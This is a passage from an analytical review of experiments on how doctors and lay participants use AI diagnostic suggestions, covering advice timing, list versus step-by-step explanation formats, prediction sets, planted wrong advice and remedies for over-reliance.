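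Accuracy was similar with serial and concurrent use. With serial use, the main diagnosis was right in 48 to 56% of cases, depending on the doctor, and the doctor's four diagnoses included the correct one in 67 to 76%. With concurrent use, the main diagnosis was right in 45 to 60% of cases for specialists and 49 to 62% for residents. The residents' four diagnoses included the correct one in 72 to 76% of cases. PULSE alone got the main diagnosis right in 57% of cases and had the correct diagnosis among its four in 79%.

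However, the doctors reached those scores in different ways. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show the range across individual doctors.

| Doctor's final main diagnosis | Serial use (5 doctors) | Concurrent use (6 doctors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, though PULSE's first suggestion was right (47 cases) | 4 to 10 | 6 to 20 |
| Right, though PULSE's first suggestion was wrong (35 cases) | 0 to 3 | 3 to 14 |

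This is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The doctors who committed to their own diagnosis first ended up agreeing with the AI most, while those who saw its output from the start departed from it more often, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The groups were tiny and made up of different doctors, and the researchers didn't assign them at random, so the difference may come from the doctors rather than the timing. Those who diagnosed first also had to go through 82 cases a second time, and some may have found it easiest to adopt the AI's answer.

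In the 35 cases in the second row, PULSE's first suggestion was wrong, but its three alternatives included the correct diagnosis in 18 of them. No serial user got more than three of the 35 right, so none can have put more than three of those 18 correct alternatives first. However, each of the five listed the correct diagnosis below first place in at least nine cases, so they didn't ignore the right answers altogether.

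The first row includes the cases in which specialists kept a wrong diagnosis despite good advice, so there were at most ten of these per serial user. Most of the diagnoses that were still wrong at the end were in cases where PULSE's first suggestion was wrong too. The correction rates of 35 to 47% mentioned earlier therefore probably do not mean that stubbornness explains more than half the errors.

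The correction rates probably cover only cases in which doctor and system disagreed, which would mean that the specialists corrected a smaller share of all their errors. If the rates covered all errors, the most experienced specialist would have gone from 46% of cases right to at least 65%, unless he or she also abandoned right diagnoses. No specialist finished above 56%, so this doctor would have had to abandon about a fifth of his or her right diagnoses. However, the researchers describe changes from right to wrong as rare, and they found that corrections outweighed such changes for every specialist.

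### When late advice works

Late suggestions changed few diagnoses in the English and Greek trials but many in Huang and colleagues' study. A French-led trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), came closer to Huang and colleagues' result. In it, 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed complex written cases. Fifty-three of them then saw suggestions from GPT-5, prepared in a fixed form, and could revise their answers.

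The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 25% of cases before GPT-5's suggestions and 58% afterwards. When the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected the error in 85 of 178 cases. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 seem to include every right first answer in the group, and GPT-5 will also have been right in many of those cases.

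The control group, which got no AI suggestions, was right in 37% of cases, compared with 25% for the other group before it saw the suggestions. This difference may be due to chance, or doctors who know a suggestion is coming may put less work into their first answer. If so, delaying the advice doesn't fully protect their independent judgement. The 20-point difference between the groups after the advice is therefore a fairer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the group that received it.

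Case difficulty explains part of the contrast with the GPs. The nephrology cases left more errors to correct, and doctors may be more willing to revise a diagnosis when they know a case is hard. But the number of errors doesn't explain the whole difference. Without help, GPs in the English trial were wrong 37% of the time. If the late group had corrected its errors at the rate implied by the nephrology results, about 43%, its accuracy would have risen by 16 points instead of 2. The English trial also showed no sign that the effect of suggestions depended on difficulty.

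The quality of the list is probably more important than its timing. GPs in the late group saw diagnoses they hadn't ruled out, in random order, with nothing else to favour one over another. GPT-5 had the correct diagnosis in its top three 77% of the time, and PULSE ranked four diagnoses after searching the medical literature. A doctor who has already settled on pneumonia has little reason to give it up for one of a dozen unranked diagnoses. However, these trials differ in country, specialty and decade, and none has randomised doctors to good and poor lists both before and after their own diagnosis.

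Sibbald and colleagues' result needs a different explanation, because Isabel is the older kind of program and still helped when its suggestions came late. Their participants listed several hypotheses, so they could add a suggestion without giving up any of their own, whereas the GPs had to name one diagnosis. The choice of outcome also matters in Everett and colleagues' trial. The two groups scored almost the same for the evidence, which makes up most of the total score, and this helped to hide the AI-first group's advantage in the final diagnosis and next steps.

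## Experiments comparing one answer, a list and a reasoned explanation

In most of the trials described so far, the doctors who had AI all got much the same kind of output. Such trials can show whether a list of diagnoses is better than no advice, but not whether it is better than a single answer, or whether either is better than one answer with the reasoning behind it. To compare these formats, researchers have to present advice in different ways to similar people working on the same cases. The radiology experiment that supplied several examples in the first section did this with three kinds of text.

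### Three texts about the same 20 patients

Spitzer and colleagues recruited American radiologists through a market research firm and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw a different type of GPT-4 text about each case: a single answer, five ranked diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation. The 101 radiologists who finished averaged 13.6 years of medical experience.

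The cases came from the Image Challenge, a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each of 20 patients, the radiologists read a short description, looked at one or two CT or MRI images and typed a diagnosis in their own words. The researchers counted only fully correct answers, so a radiologist who wrote "metabolic toxicity" for a patient with manganese poisoning scored nothing. The results were similar when they also accepted partly correct answers.

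The paper dates the experiment to November and December 2025, but the year is probably a misprint for 2024. *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from March 2025, had already reported the same number of assessments and the same results.

| Text shown | Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | Agreement with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
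| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 24 | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 13 of 20 in first place, 16 of 20 anywhere | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The last column gives ranges because the researchers calculated separate rates for wrong diagnoses with sound explanations and wrong diagnoses with faulty ones. All of GPT-4's wrong step-by-step answers had faulty explanations.

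Only the step-by-step explanations improved accuracy over working without AI by more than chance could easily explain. Their 12-point gain amounts to between two and three extra correct diagnoses out of 20. The step-by-step group scored 7.2 points higher than the single-answer group (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than the list group (interval 3.2 to 16.3).

Being a specialist didn't make the list more useful. Radiologists reading cases from their own field gained 13 points from the step-by-step explanations and about 4 from the list, a gain that could be due to chance. They rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that asked its staff which worked best might not have noticed a difference.

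### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoned explanation helped because a radiologist who can follow the steps can check them, accept good advice and reject bad advice. According to a news item from LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital where several of them work, short answers and "unelaborated lists" can create misplaced confidence in the AI's suggestions.

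Radiologists were no better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning than when they saw a short answer. They agreed with 30% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and with 25 to 31% when they saw hardly any.

The published percentages imply that the step-by-step group's entire 7.2-point advantage over the single-answer group came from cases in which GPT-4 was right. The step-by-step group agreed with a correct GPT-4 diagnosis in 340 of its 460 assessments (73.9%), compared with 320 of 480 (66.7%) in the single-answer group. GPT-4 was right about one more patient when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses slightly more often (92% against 89%).

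Radiologists in the step-by-step group accepted 94% of right diagnoses with faulty explanations and 91% of those with sound ones. If they had been checking the steps, they should have accepted the diagnoses with faulty explanations less often. They may have recognised the right answer and skimmed the explanation, which would be sensible but isn't the mechanism the paper proposes.

The paper's own example shows that an explanation can overstate the evidence even when the diagnosis is right. For the woman with a tumour in the eye and masses in the liver, GPT-4's step-by-step text correctly diagnoses melanoma, but one of its six supporting points is headed "Pathological Confirmation". The case description says only that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue, and gives no laboratory result.

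### Why the list may have done badly

The list group agreed with wrong advice 63 to 80% of the time, more than twice the rate in the other two groups. Spitzer and colleagues offer the fault-tree argument as one explanation, since five named options may look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth.

A doctor's agreement with an AI system's wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that the system influenced the doctor, because doctors often reach the same wrong diagnosis without its help. In Cusacovich and colleagues' trial, family doctors who couldn't see the assistant's wrong suggestion matched it 40% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues don't report how often radiologists without AI gave the same wrong diagnoses that GPT-4 listed first.

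The three formats also contained different kinds of errors. For the woman with melanoma, GPT-4's list began with metastatic carcinoma, which is the wrong cancer but is right that a cancer has spread. A radiologist who saw masses in the eye, liver and lymph nodes might well write "metastatic cancer" without reading the list, and would probably count as having followed it. If more of the list's errors were partly right in this way, radiologists would agree with them more often whatever the format.

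The comparison rests on few errors, since the single answers were wrong about five patients and the step-by-step explanations about four. Although dozens of radiologists read each text, one unusually convincing or silly text could still shift the rates a lot.

It is unclear which cases the 63 to 80% covers. The paper describes it as agreement with the first diagnosis on the list, which was wrong for seven patients. But the same analysis gives agreement rates of 87.7% and 75.0% for lists that the researchers counted as right. With 30 radiologists, those percentages can't come from dividing the 13 cases with a correct first diagnosis into two groups. They can come from dividing 16 cases (263 of 300 answers and 135 of 180), and 16 lists had the right diagnosis somewhere on them.

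The researchers may therefore have counted a list as wrong only when all five diagnoses were wrong, which happened for four patients. If so, the figure describes what radiologists did when the list did not contain the correct diagnosis. It would not measure how often they reject a wrong first suggestion and choose a correct one lower on the list.

### The right diagnosis in second place

GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis second for three patients and never listed it third, fourth or fifth. Cutting each list from five diagnoses to two would therefore have removed 60 wrong diagnoses across the 20 patients and no correct ones.

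Only 90 answers in the experiment, from 30 radiologists on three patients, could show whether doctors choose a correct alternative listed below a wrong first suggestion. The paper's main text doesn't give the number who did. It says that the results are consistent when agreement is based on all five diagnoses, but that measure also counts a radiologist who rejects a wrong first suggestion in favour of a wrong third one. The researchers have published the individual answers, so anyone could count how many of the 90 chose the correct alternative.

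Three patients are too few to settle much, though the count would be interesting. Huang and colleagues' study of hormone disorders had 18 such cases. Spitzer and colleagues also asked for only one diagnosis, so radiologists could not record that they thought the second entry nearly as likely as the first.

### Format or content?

GPT-4 wrote the three texts separately, and the step-by-step prompt produced better diagnoses. Someone who copied the first diagnosis in each text would have scored 80% with the step-by-step explanations and 65% with the lists. The radiologists' scores with the two formats differed by 9.7 points, or about two cases in 20. The better diagnoses could explain that whole difference, but radiologists didn't copy everything, so some of it may still come from the format.

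In one analysis, the researchers tried to separate the effect of format from that of content by adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct answer were still 2.8 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with lists. But unless they stated otherwise, the researchers counted a list as correct if any of its five diagnoses was correct. If they did so in this analysis, they treated a correct diagnosis in second place the same as one GPT-4 gave as its answer, and so adjusted for only part of the difference in content.

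Another analysis covered only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was 78% without AI, 90% with a single answer, 96% with a list and 94% with a step-by-step explanation. These percentages are consistent with the analysis covering eight of the 20 cases, and accuracy that high suggests that GPT-4 was right in all eight. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the format matters little when the advice is right, but it can't show how the formats compare when the advice is wrong.

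A third analysis adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and familiarity with medical AI. According to the paper, the advantage of step-by-step explanations over lists was then only 3.9 points and could be due to chance (interval −3.9 to 11.7). This may be a mistake that makes the result look weaker than it was, because the same passage gives 7.0 points, with an identical interval, for both a comparison with the control group and a comparison with the single answer. The 7.0 and 3.9 look like the gains over no AI from a single answer and from a list, respectively. If so, step-by-step explanations gained 15.1 points over no AI and stayed about 11 points ahead of lists.

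So the radiologists' backgrounds probably don't explain the result, but GPT-4's uneven accuracy might. A better experiment would keep the diagnoses the same and vary only how they are presented. For example, it could show the same wrong first diagnosis alone, with its reasoning, or with the correct alternative below it.

It should also be clear about what kind of list it tests. The paper's results section describes a short justification for each entry, but its discussion says the list had no explicit reasoning for each option. The published example gives a sentence or two of reasoning about each diagnosis, including evidence against the four lower ones. For example, it points out that an eye inflammation wouldn't explain the masses in the liver. The hospital's phrase "unelaborated lists" therefore doesn't describe what these radiologists read. Their list gave reasons for and against several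 diagnoses in about as many words as the step-by-step explanation used to argue for one.

Research on skin images has used simpler displays. Tschandl and colleagues (2020), cited by Spitzer and colleagues, compared probabilities for several skin diagnoses with other ways of showing an AI system's output. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a more recent study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its partners. That study compared a single prediction and its confidence with versions that added similar images, heat maps or a language model's explanation. The benefits and risks of the explanations varied with the user's expertise.

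### When the better argument is for the wrong diagnosis

A second radiology experiment looked at how good the reasoning was. Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul published it in *Radiology* in August 2026, and AuntMinnie covered it in *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans.

According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, each reader worked alone and then with one of two randomly assigned AI set-ups. In one, GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27%. Newer models have surpassed both, but the GPT-4o set-up matters because it produced a lot of wrong advice in fluent prose.

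The readers chose from multiple-choice options, so they could already see the competing diagnoses. The AI added an argument for one of them. The readers were much like a doctor who knows that the diagnosis is pneumonia or embolism and needs a reason to prefer one.

The researchers scored the quality of each argument out of five. Better arguments made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). Both effects were unlikely to be due to chance.

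In one case, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection, which three of five readers initially misdiagnosed. GPT suggested the right diagnosis with an argument that scored five, and all five readers ended up choosing that diagnosis. In another, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lung. GPT wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, another type of tumour, with an argument that scored four, and four of the five readers accepted it.

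Some invented starting rates make the odds ratios easier to judge. Suppose readers reject 20% of right suggestions and accept 40% of wrong ones, and that the ratios apply to one extra point of quality. With that extra point, readers would reject about 16% of right suggestions and accept about 53% of wrong ones. Per 100 cases, they would accept roughly three more right suggestions and three more wrong ones if the system is right in 76, but one more right suggestion and ten more wrong ones if it is right in 27.

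This overstates the harm, because some readers who accept a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway. But it shows why better writing can't safely replace better diagnoses. At 95% accuracy, the same improvement would help about five times as often as it hurt.

The researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad arguments to the same suggestion, so part of the effect may come from the diagnoses themselves. A plausible wrong diagnosis is easier to argue for than an absurd one, and readers are also more likely to believe it without any argument. Four readers may have accepted the wrong diagnosis of synovial sarcoma because the case resembled it, rather than because the argument was good.

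More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), as were more confident readers, to a smaller extent (0.80). The model's expressed confidence was also associated with appropriate use of its advice, though less strongly among experts. RT Medical concludes that doctors should record their own diagnosis before consulting the model, to preserve their confidence. The advice is reasonable, but every reader had already worked through the cases alone, so the study couldn't show whether the order matters.

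In both experiments, doctors accepted correct diagnoses more readily when they came with explanations. Neither experiment gives good evidence that explanations help doctors reject wrong diagnoses, and Song and colleagues found that good explanations may make doctors worse at it. That result seems to contradict Spitzer and colleagues' claim that reasoning helps doctors catch errors, but it conflicts less with the figures above than with the claim itself.

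### Lists that get shorter when the model is sure

All of GPT-4's lists had five entries, whether the case was easy or hard. A prediction set instead lists more answers when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make use of this variation in length.

The study had 450 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person did one of three tasks: naming everyday objects in photographs that appeared for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers and 50 saw a prediction set. Participants could always choose an answer that wasn't on the list.

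The researchers used the same model to produce both kinds of list, and they set the error rate so that both contained the right answer about equally often. They told participants the error rate but left out the model's ranking and scores. The two kinds of list therefore differed mainly in length. The prediction sets had between 1.7 and 2.5 entries on average, depending on the task.

People were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists of three answers in all three tasks. The differences were of medium size and unlikely to be due to chance. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with the fixed lists. People were also clearly more accurate with the fixed lists than with no help in two of the tasks, but in the object task the benefit could be due to chance.

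Most of the extra benefit came from prediction sets with only one answer, which the model produced when it was confident. People mostly got these cases right. The fixed list showed the same answer with two wrong alternatives, which people could choose instead.

Results with a stronger object-recognition model supported the same conclusion. Accuracy improved a lot with prediction sets, because more of them shrank to one entry, but much less with fixed lists, because those still had three entries. When the researchers made the sets in the emotion task longer without changing how often they included the correct answer, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

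This is evidence for offering alternatives, but only where the model is unsure. That is a problem in medicine, because a doctor most needs an alternative when the first suggestion is wrong, and a model that is confidently wrong will produce a set containing only the wrong diagnosis. Cresswell and colleagues point out that the promised error rate may not hold among sets of a particular size. They also found that where the model was poor at recognising a type of object, such as bandages or batteries, people tended to do worse with its help than alone.

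Participants rarely chose an answer outside either kind of list. In the object task, the fixed list left out the right answer 5% of the time, but people chose an answer outside it only 3% of the time. So in at least two of every five cases where the right answer was missing, they must have chosen a wrong answer from the list. With prediction sets, people chose an answer outside the set about as often as the stated error rate implied, but not necessarily when the set left out the right answer.

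In two of the three tasks, the model alone did better than people with either kind of list, so people would have done better by always accepting its first suggestion. In the emotion task, its top answer was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more than people achieved with its prediction sets.

### Making people choose from the list

If people often do worse than the list, one remedy is to make them choose from it. Straitouri and colleagues had proposed this based on the simulation described earlier. Two of them then tested it on people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023).

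In the study, 2,751 people recruited through Prolific made 194,407 choices about 1,200 images, each of which belonged to one of 16 categories such as animals and vehicles. In the strict version, people had to pick an answer from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and choose any category. Without help, people were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the image classifier.

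The strict version, which required people to choose from the set, gave higher accuracy than the lenient one across the whole range of error rates that the researchers considered competitive. In the lenient version, people who chose answers outside the set lowered their accuracy overall.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because being allowed to answer outside the set helps only people who can tell when the right answer is missing from it. Suppose the set contains the right answer for 95 of 100 images. Someone who answers outside the set ten times can be right at most five times, and only if those ten include all five images for which the set is wrong. In the other five cases, the right answer was in the set they rejected.

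People in the study were also more accurate with shorter sets, as long as the set still included the right answer and the image wasn't too easy. That fits Cresswell and colleagues' result, which came from a different task and a different way of making people choose.

### Would doctors respond in the same way?

Neither the forced choice study nor the one by Cresswell and colleagues tested doctors or anything like a diagnosis. The participants in the forced choice study were members of the public labelling everyday images, although the paper calls them "human experts". Cresswell and colleagues chose tasks that needed only fluent English.

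The finding about list length is probably the most applicable to experts, because extra wrong options give anyone more chances to go wrong and experts also have limited time. The bottom three entries on all of GPT-4's radiology lists were wrong, so a doctor would have lost nothing if the system had left them out. But that result comes from one model and 20 patients. McDuff and colleagues' AMIE ranked the right diagnosis second to tenth for about 30% of patients, so a strict limit would have left out more correct diagnoses.

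Forced choice transfers least well from photographs to medicine, because a doctor who has examined the patient may have information that the classifier lacks. Omitting the right answer is also much more harmful in medicine. If a doctor suspects embolism and the system leaves it out of the options, the patient could die, even if the system raises average accuracy.

Every experiment in this section asked people for one answer, so a second possibility counted as useful only if it replaced the first. They could not show whether a doctor would keep pneumonia as the diagnosis but also order a scan for embolism.

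## Experiments with wrong advice, and attempts to reduce over-reliance

When an AI system correctly suggests pneumonia and the doctor writes "pneumonia", researchers can't tell whether the doctor relied on the system or would have made that diagnosis anyway. To measure reliance, they therefore knowingly give people wrong advice, often planting the errors themselves.

An experiment with wrong advice still needs a comparison group that gets no advice. Suppose the system suggests pneumonia for the woman with the clot, and 70 of 100 doctors write "pneumonia". If 55 of another 100 doctors write it without advice, the system misled only about 15 of the first 100.

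Researchers can plant errors in the advice rather than rely on a model's own mistakes. A strong model makes few mistakes, and often in cases that doctors find hard too. Planting errors lets researchers show the same case to two groups, one with right advice and one with wrong. They can also set the error rate, so their findings about people depend less on how good the model was. However, participants see far more bad advice than they would get from a good system. In most of the experiments below, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong.

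### Doctors who got wrong advice

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., *JAMA*, 2023) reports a large experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 457 American hospital clinicians whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused patients' breathing to fail. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

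Some of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray each prediction was based on. A map that highlights the wrong part of the image could in principle reveal that the model is unreliable. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with the maps and 11.3 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Language models can mislead doctors too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Half got the advice unaltered, and the other half got advice with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

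The physicians who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so these averages must understate the effect of the errors. If they did as well as the other group when the advice was sound, their first diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

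That is a drop of almost 29 points, but it compares bad advice with good advice. The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so part of the drop may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who never opened the advice can't have been misled by it, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger. The course clearly didn't protect physicians completely, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

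### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion may be able to correct the mistake when the treatment doesn't work. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from such evidence. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

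In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated patients. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated how well it worked in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

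The physicians' own choices made the AI's labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other. To spot the error, a physician had to compare recovery among treated patients in the two groups rather than the overall recovery rates.

The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, removed that trap. The drug had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it, whatever their label. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

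Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the system was untested. No group received labels from a human expert, so the experiments can't show that AI labels are especially persuasive. But the physicians got instant feedback on 60 similar patients, which is much better evidence than a doctor on a ward usually gets about a single wrong suggestion.

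Physicians in the first experiment also rated how reliable they thought the AI was, giving it 3.65 out of 5 on average. Their ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the labels, so asking doctors whether they trust a system may be a poor way to find out whether they over-rely on it.

### A traffic light beside the advice

After the first trial, Qazi's team tested a nudge as a remedy. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report on 72 physicians with AI training who each diagnosed six cases, three of which again contained planted errors. The physicians had optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which has also since been surpassed.

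One group of physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a coloured signal for each case. According to the trial's registration, reproduced under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each rated their confidence in the advice. The signal was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

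Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice. If all of it did, scores in the three cases with wrong advice were about 15 points higher. The trial also can't show which of the two cues helped.

This remedy would probably work less well in practice than in the experiment, because the errors were planted. The researchers altered the advice, then had three models that hadn't made the errors judge it. GPT-5.1, one of the three, should spot an inserted mistake more easily than one it would make itself. The other two models may also make the same mistakes as GPT-5.1, in which case the signal could be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

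Even a correct red signal is only a warning to be careful. It wouldn't direct the woman's doctor to consider an embolism or look at her calf.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

A system can also withhold predictions that are likely to do harm, an approach called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 259 clinicians, using the same three causes of breathing failure as in 2023. The model, an image and data classifier, scored each cause separately from 0 to 100.

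Each clinician first treated three written cases without AI and then six with it. In those six, one randomly chosen group saw every prediction. The other group saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones. The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
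| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It almost eliminated the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. The paper's title says that selective prediction "increases false negatives", which is true compared with working without AI but not compared with showing the wrong predictions.

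The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42%. Neither could explain the similarity between the two groups with AI, because both groups saw their cases at the same stage.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have come to mind more easily. This resembles the fault-tree result, in which people paid too little attention to what a diagram left out. Here, though, the screen still named the disease whose prediction was missing, and patients could have more than one of the three diseases, so clinicians could treat that disease without giving up another diagnosis.

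Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would show some confident errors and withhold more correct predictions.

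### Making people think before they see the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a different approach called cognitive forcing, which interrupts people before they can accept an answer automatically. In one version, people decided first and could revise their decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

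The 199 participants were lay people recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The researchers simulated the AI to control what kind of errors it made and how often. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing also reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. However, people who had no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

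The kind of error matters for anyone designing a list of diagnoses. The AI displayed the ingredients it had recognised, but the list left out the right one. Almost nobody chose that ingredient, even though it was visible in the photograph and included in the menu of about ten options. The display also recommended a particular wrong ingredient, so the omission can't account for the whole effect, but the result shows how easily people can overlook something visible when an AI system has missed it too.

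Cognitive forcing made no clear difference to overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. These averages imply that when the AI was right, cognitive forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%. The extra thinking helped people reject bad suggestions, but it seems to have led them to reject some good ones too.

The three versions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than a short wait. The experiments on timing gave mixed evidence on whether judging first helps doctors.

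Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to give worse ratings to the designs that most reduced their over-reliance. A hospital that let its staff choose between designs might well end up with the one that leads to the most over-reliance. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from the forcing designs.

### Does showing an alternative help?

Showing lay people another answer, or the evidence for one, can make them follow wrong advice less often. But they usually also reject more good advice, so they don't necessarily become more accurate. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with doctors. In the closest experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's five-item lists agreed with its wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw a single answer, although the lists also contained different errors from the single answers.

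The most direct test of showing people an AI's second most likely answer is *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. Lay participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. One display explained the AI's two most likely answers instead of only the first. Another did so only when the AI was unsure. Neither display made people clearly more accurate than seeing the AI's answer with its confidence. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) summarises the study as finding that explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

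The alternative can also come from a second adviser. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Zhuoran Lu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments in which lay participants got an AI recommendation and a second opinion. When participants always saw both, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. When participants could choose when to ask another person, over-reliance sometimes fell without a rise in under-reliance. That may be because they asked mainly when they already had doubts, in which case the option to ask wouldn't help a doctor who is confident and wrong.

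Reingold and colleagues tested a second opinion that came with an explanation. They asked 178 lay participants to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, with help from a model that misclassified 8 of the 20 reviews. One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second group also saw the words supporting it highlighted. A third group saw all of that plus a "dissenting explanation", which was a second model's opposite prediction with its own supporting words highlighted.

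People who saw the dissent followed the first model's errors significantly less often than people who saw only that model's explanation. They also followed those errors less often than a fourth group, who saw the words for and against the prediction according to the first model alone. The dissent group and the fourth group both saw evidence on both sides, so more information can't fully explain the difference between them. Perhaps people take an objection more seriously when it comes from another model.

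The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, and Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that the dissent didn't merely make people reject everything. That is fair, but if accuracy truly stayed the same, people also rejected one extra right prediction for every extra wrong one, because each review is either real or fake and rejecting a prediction gives the right answer only when the prediction is wrong.

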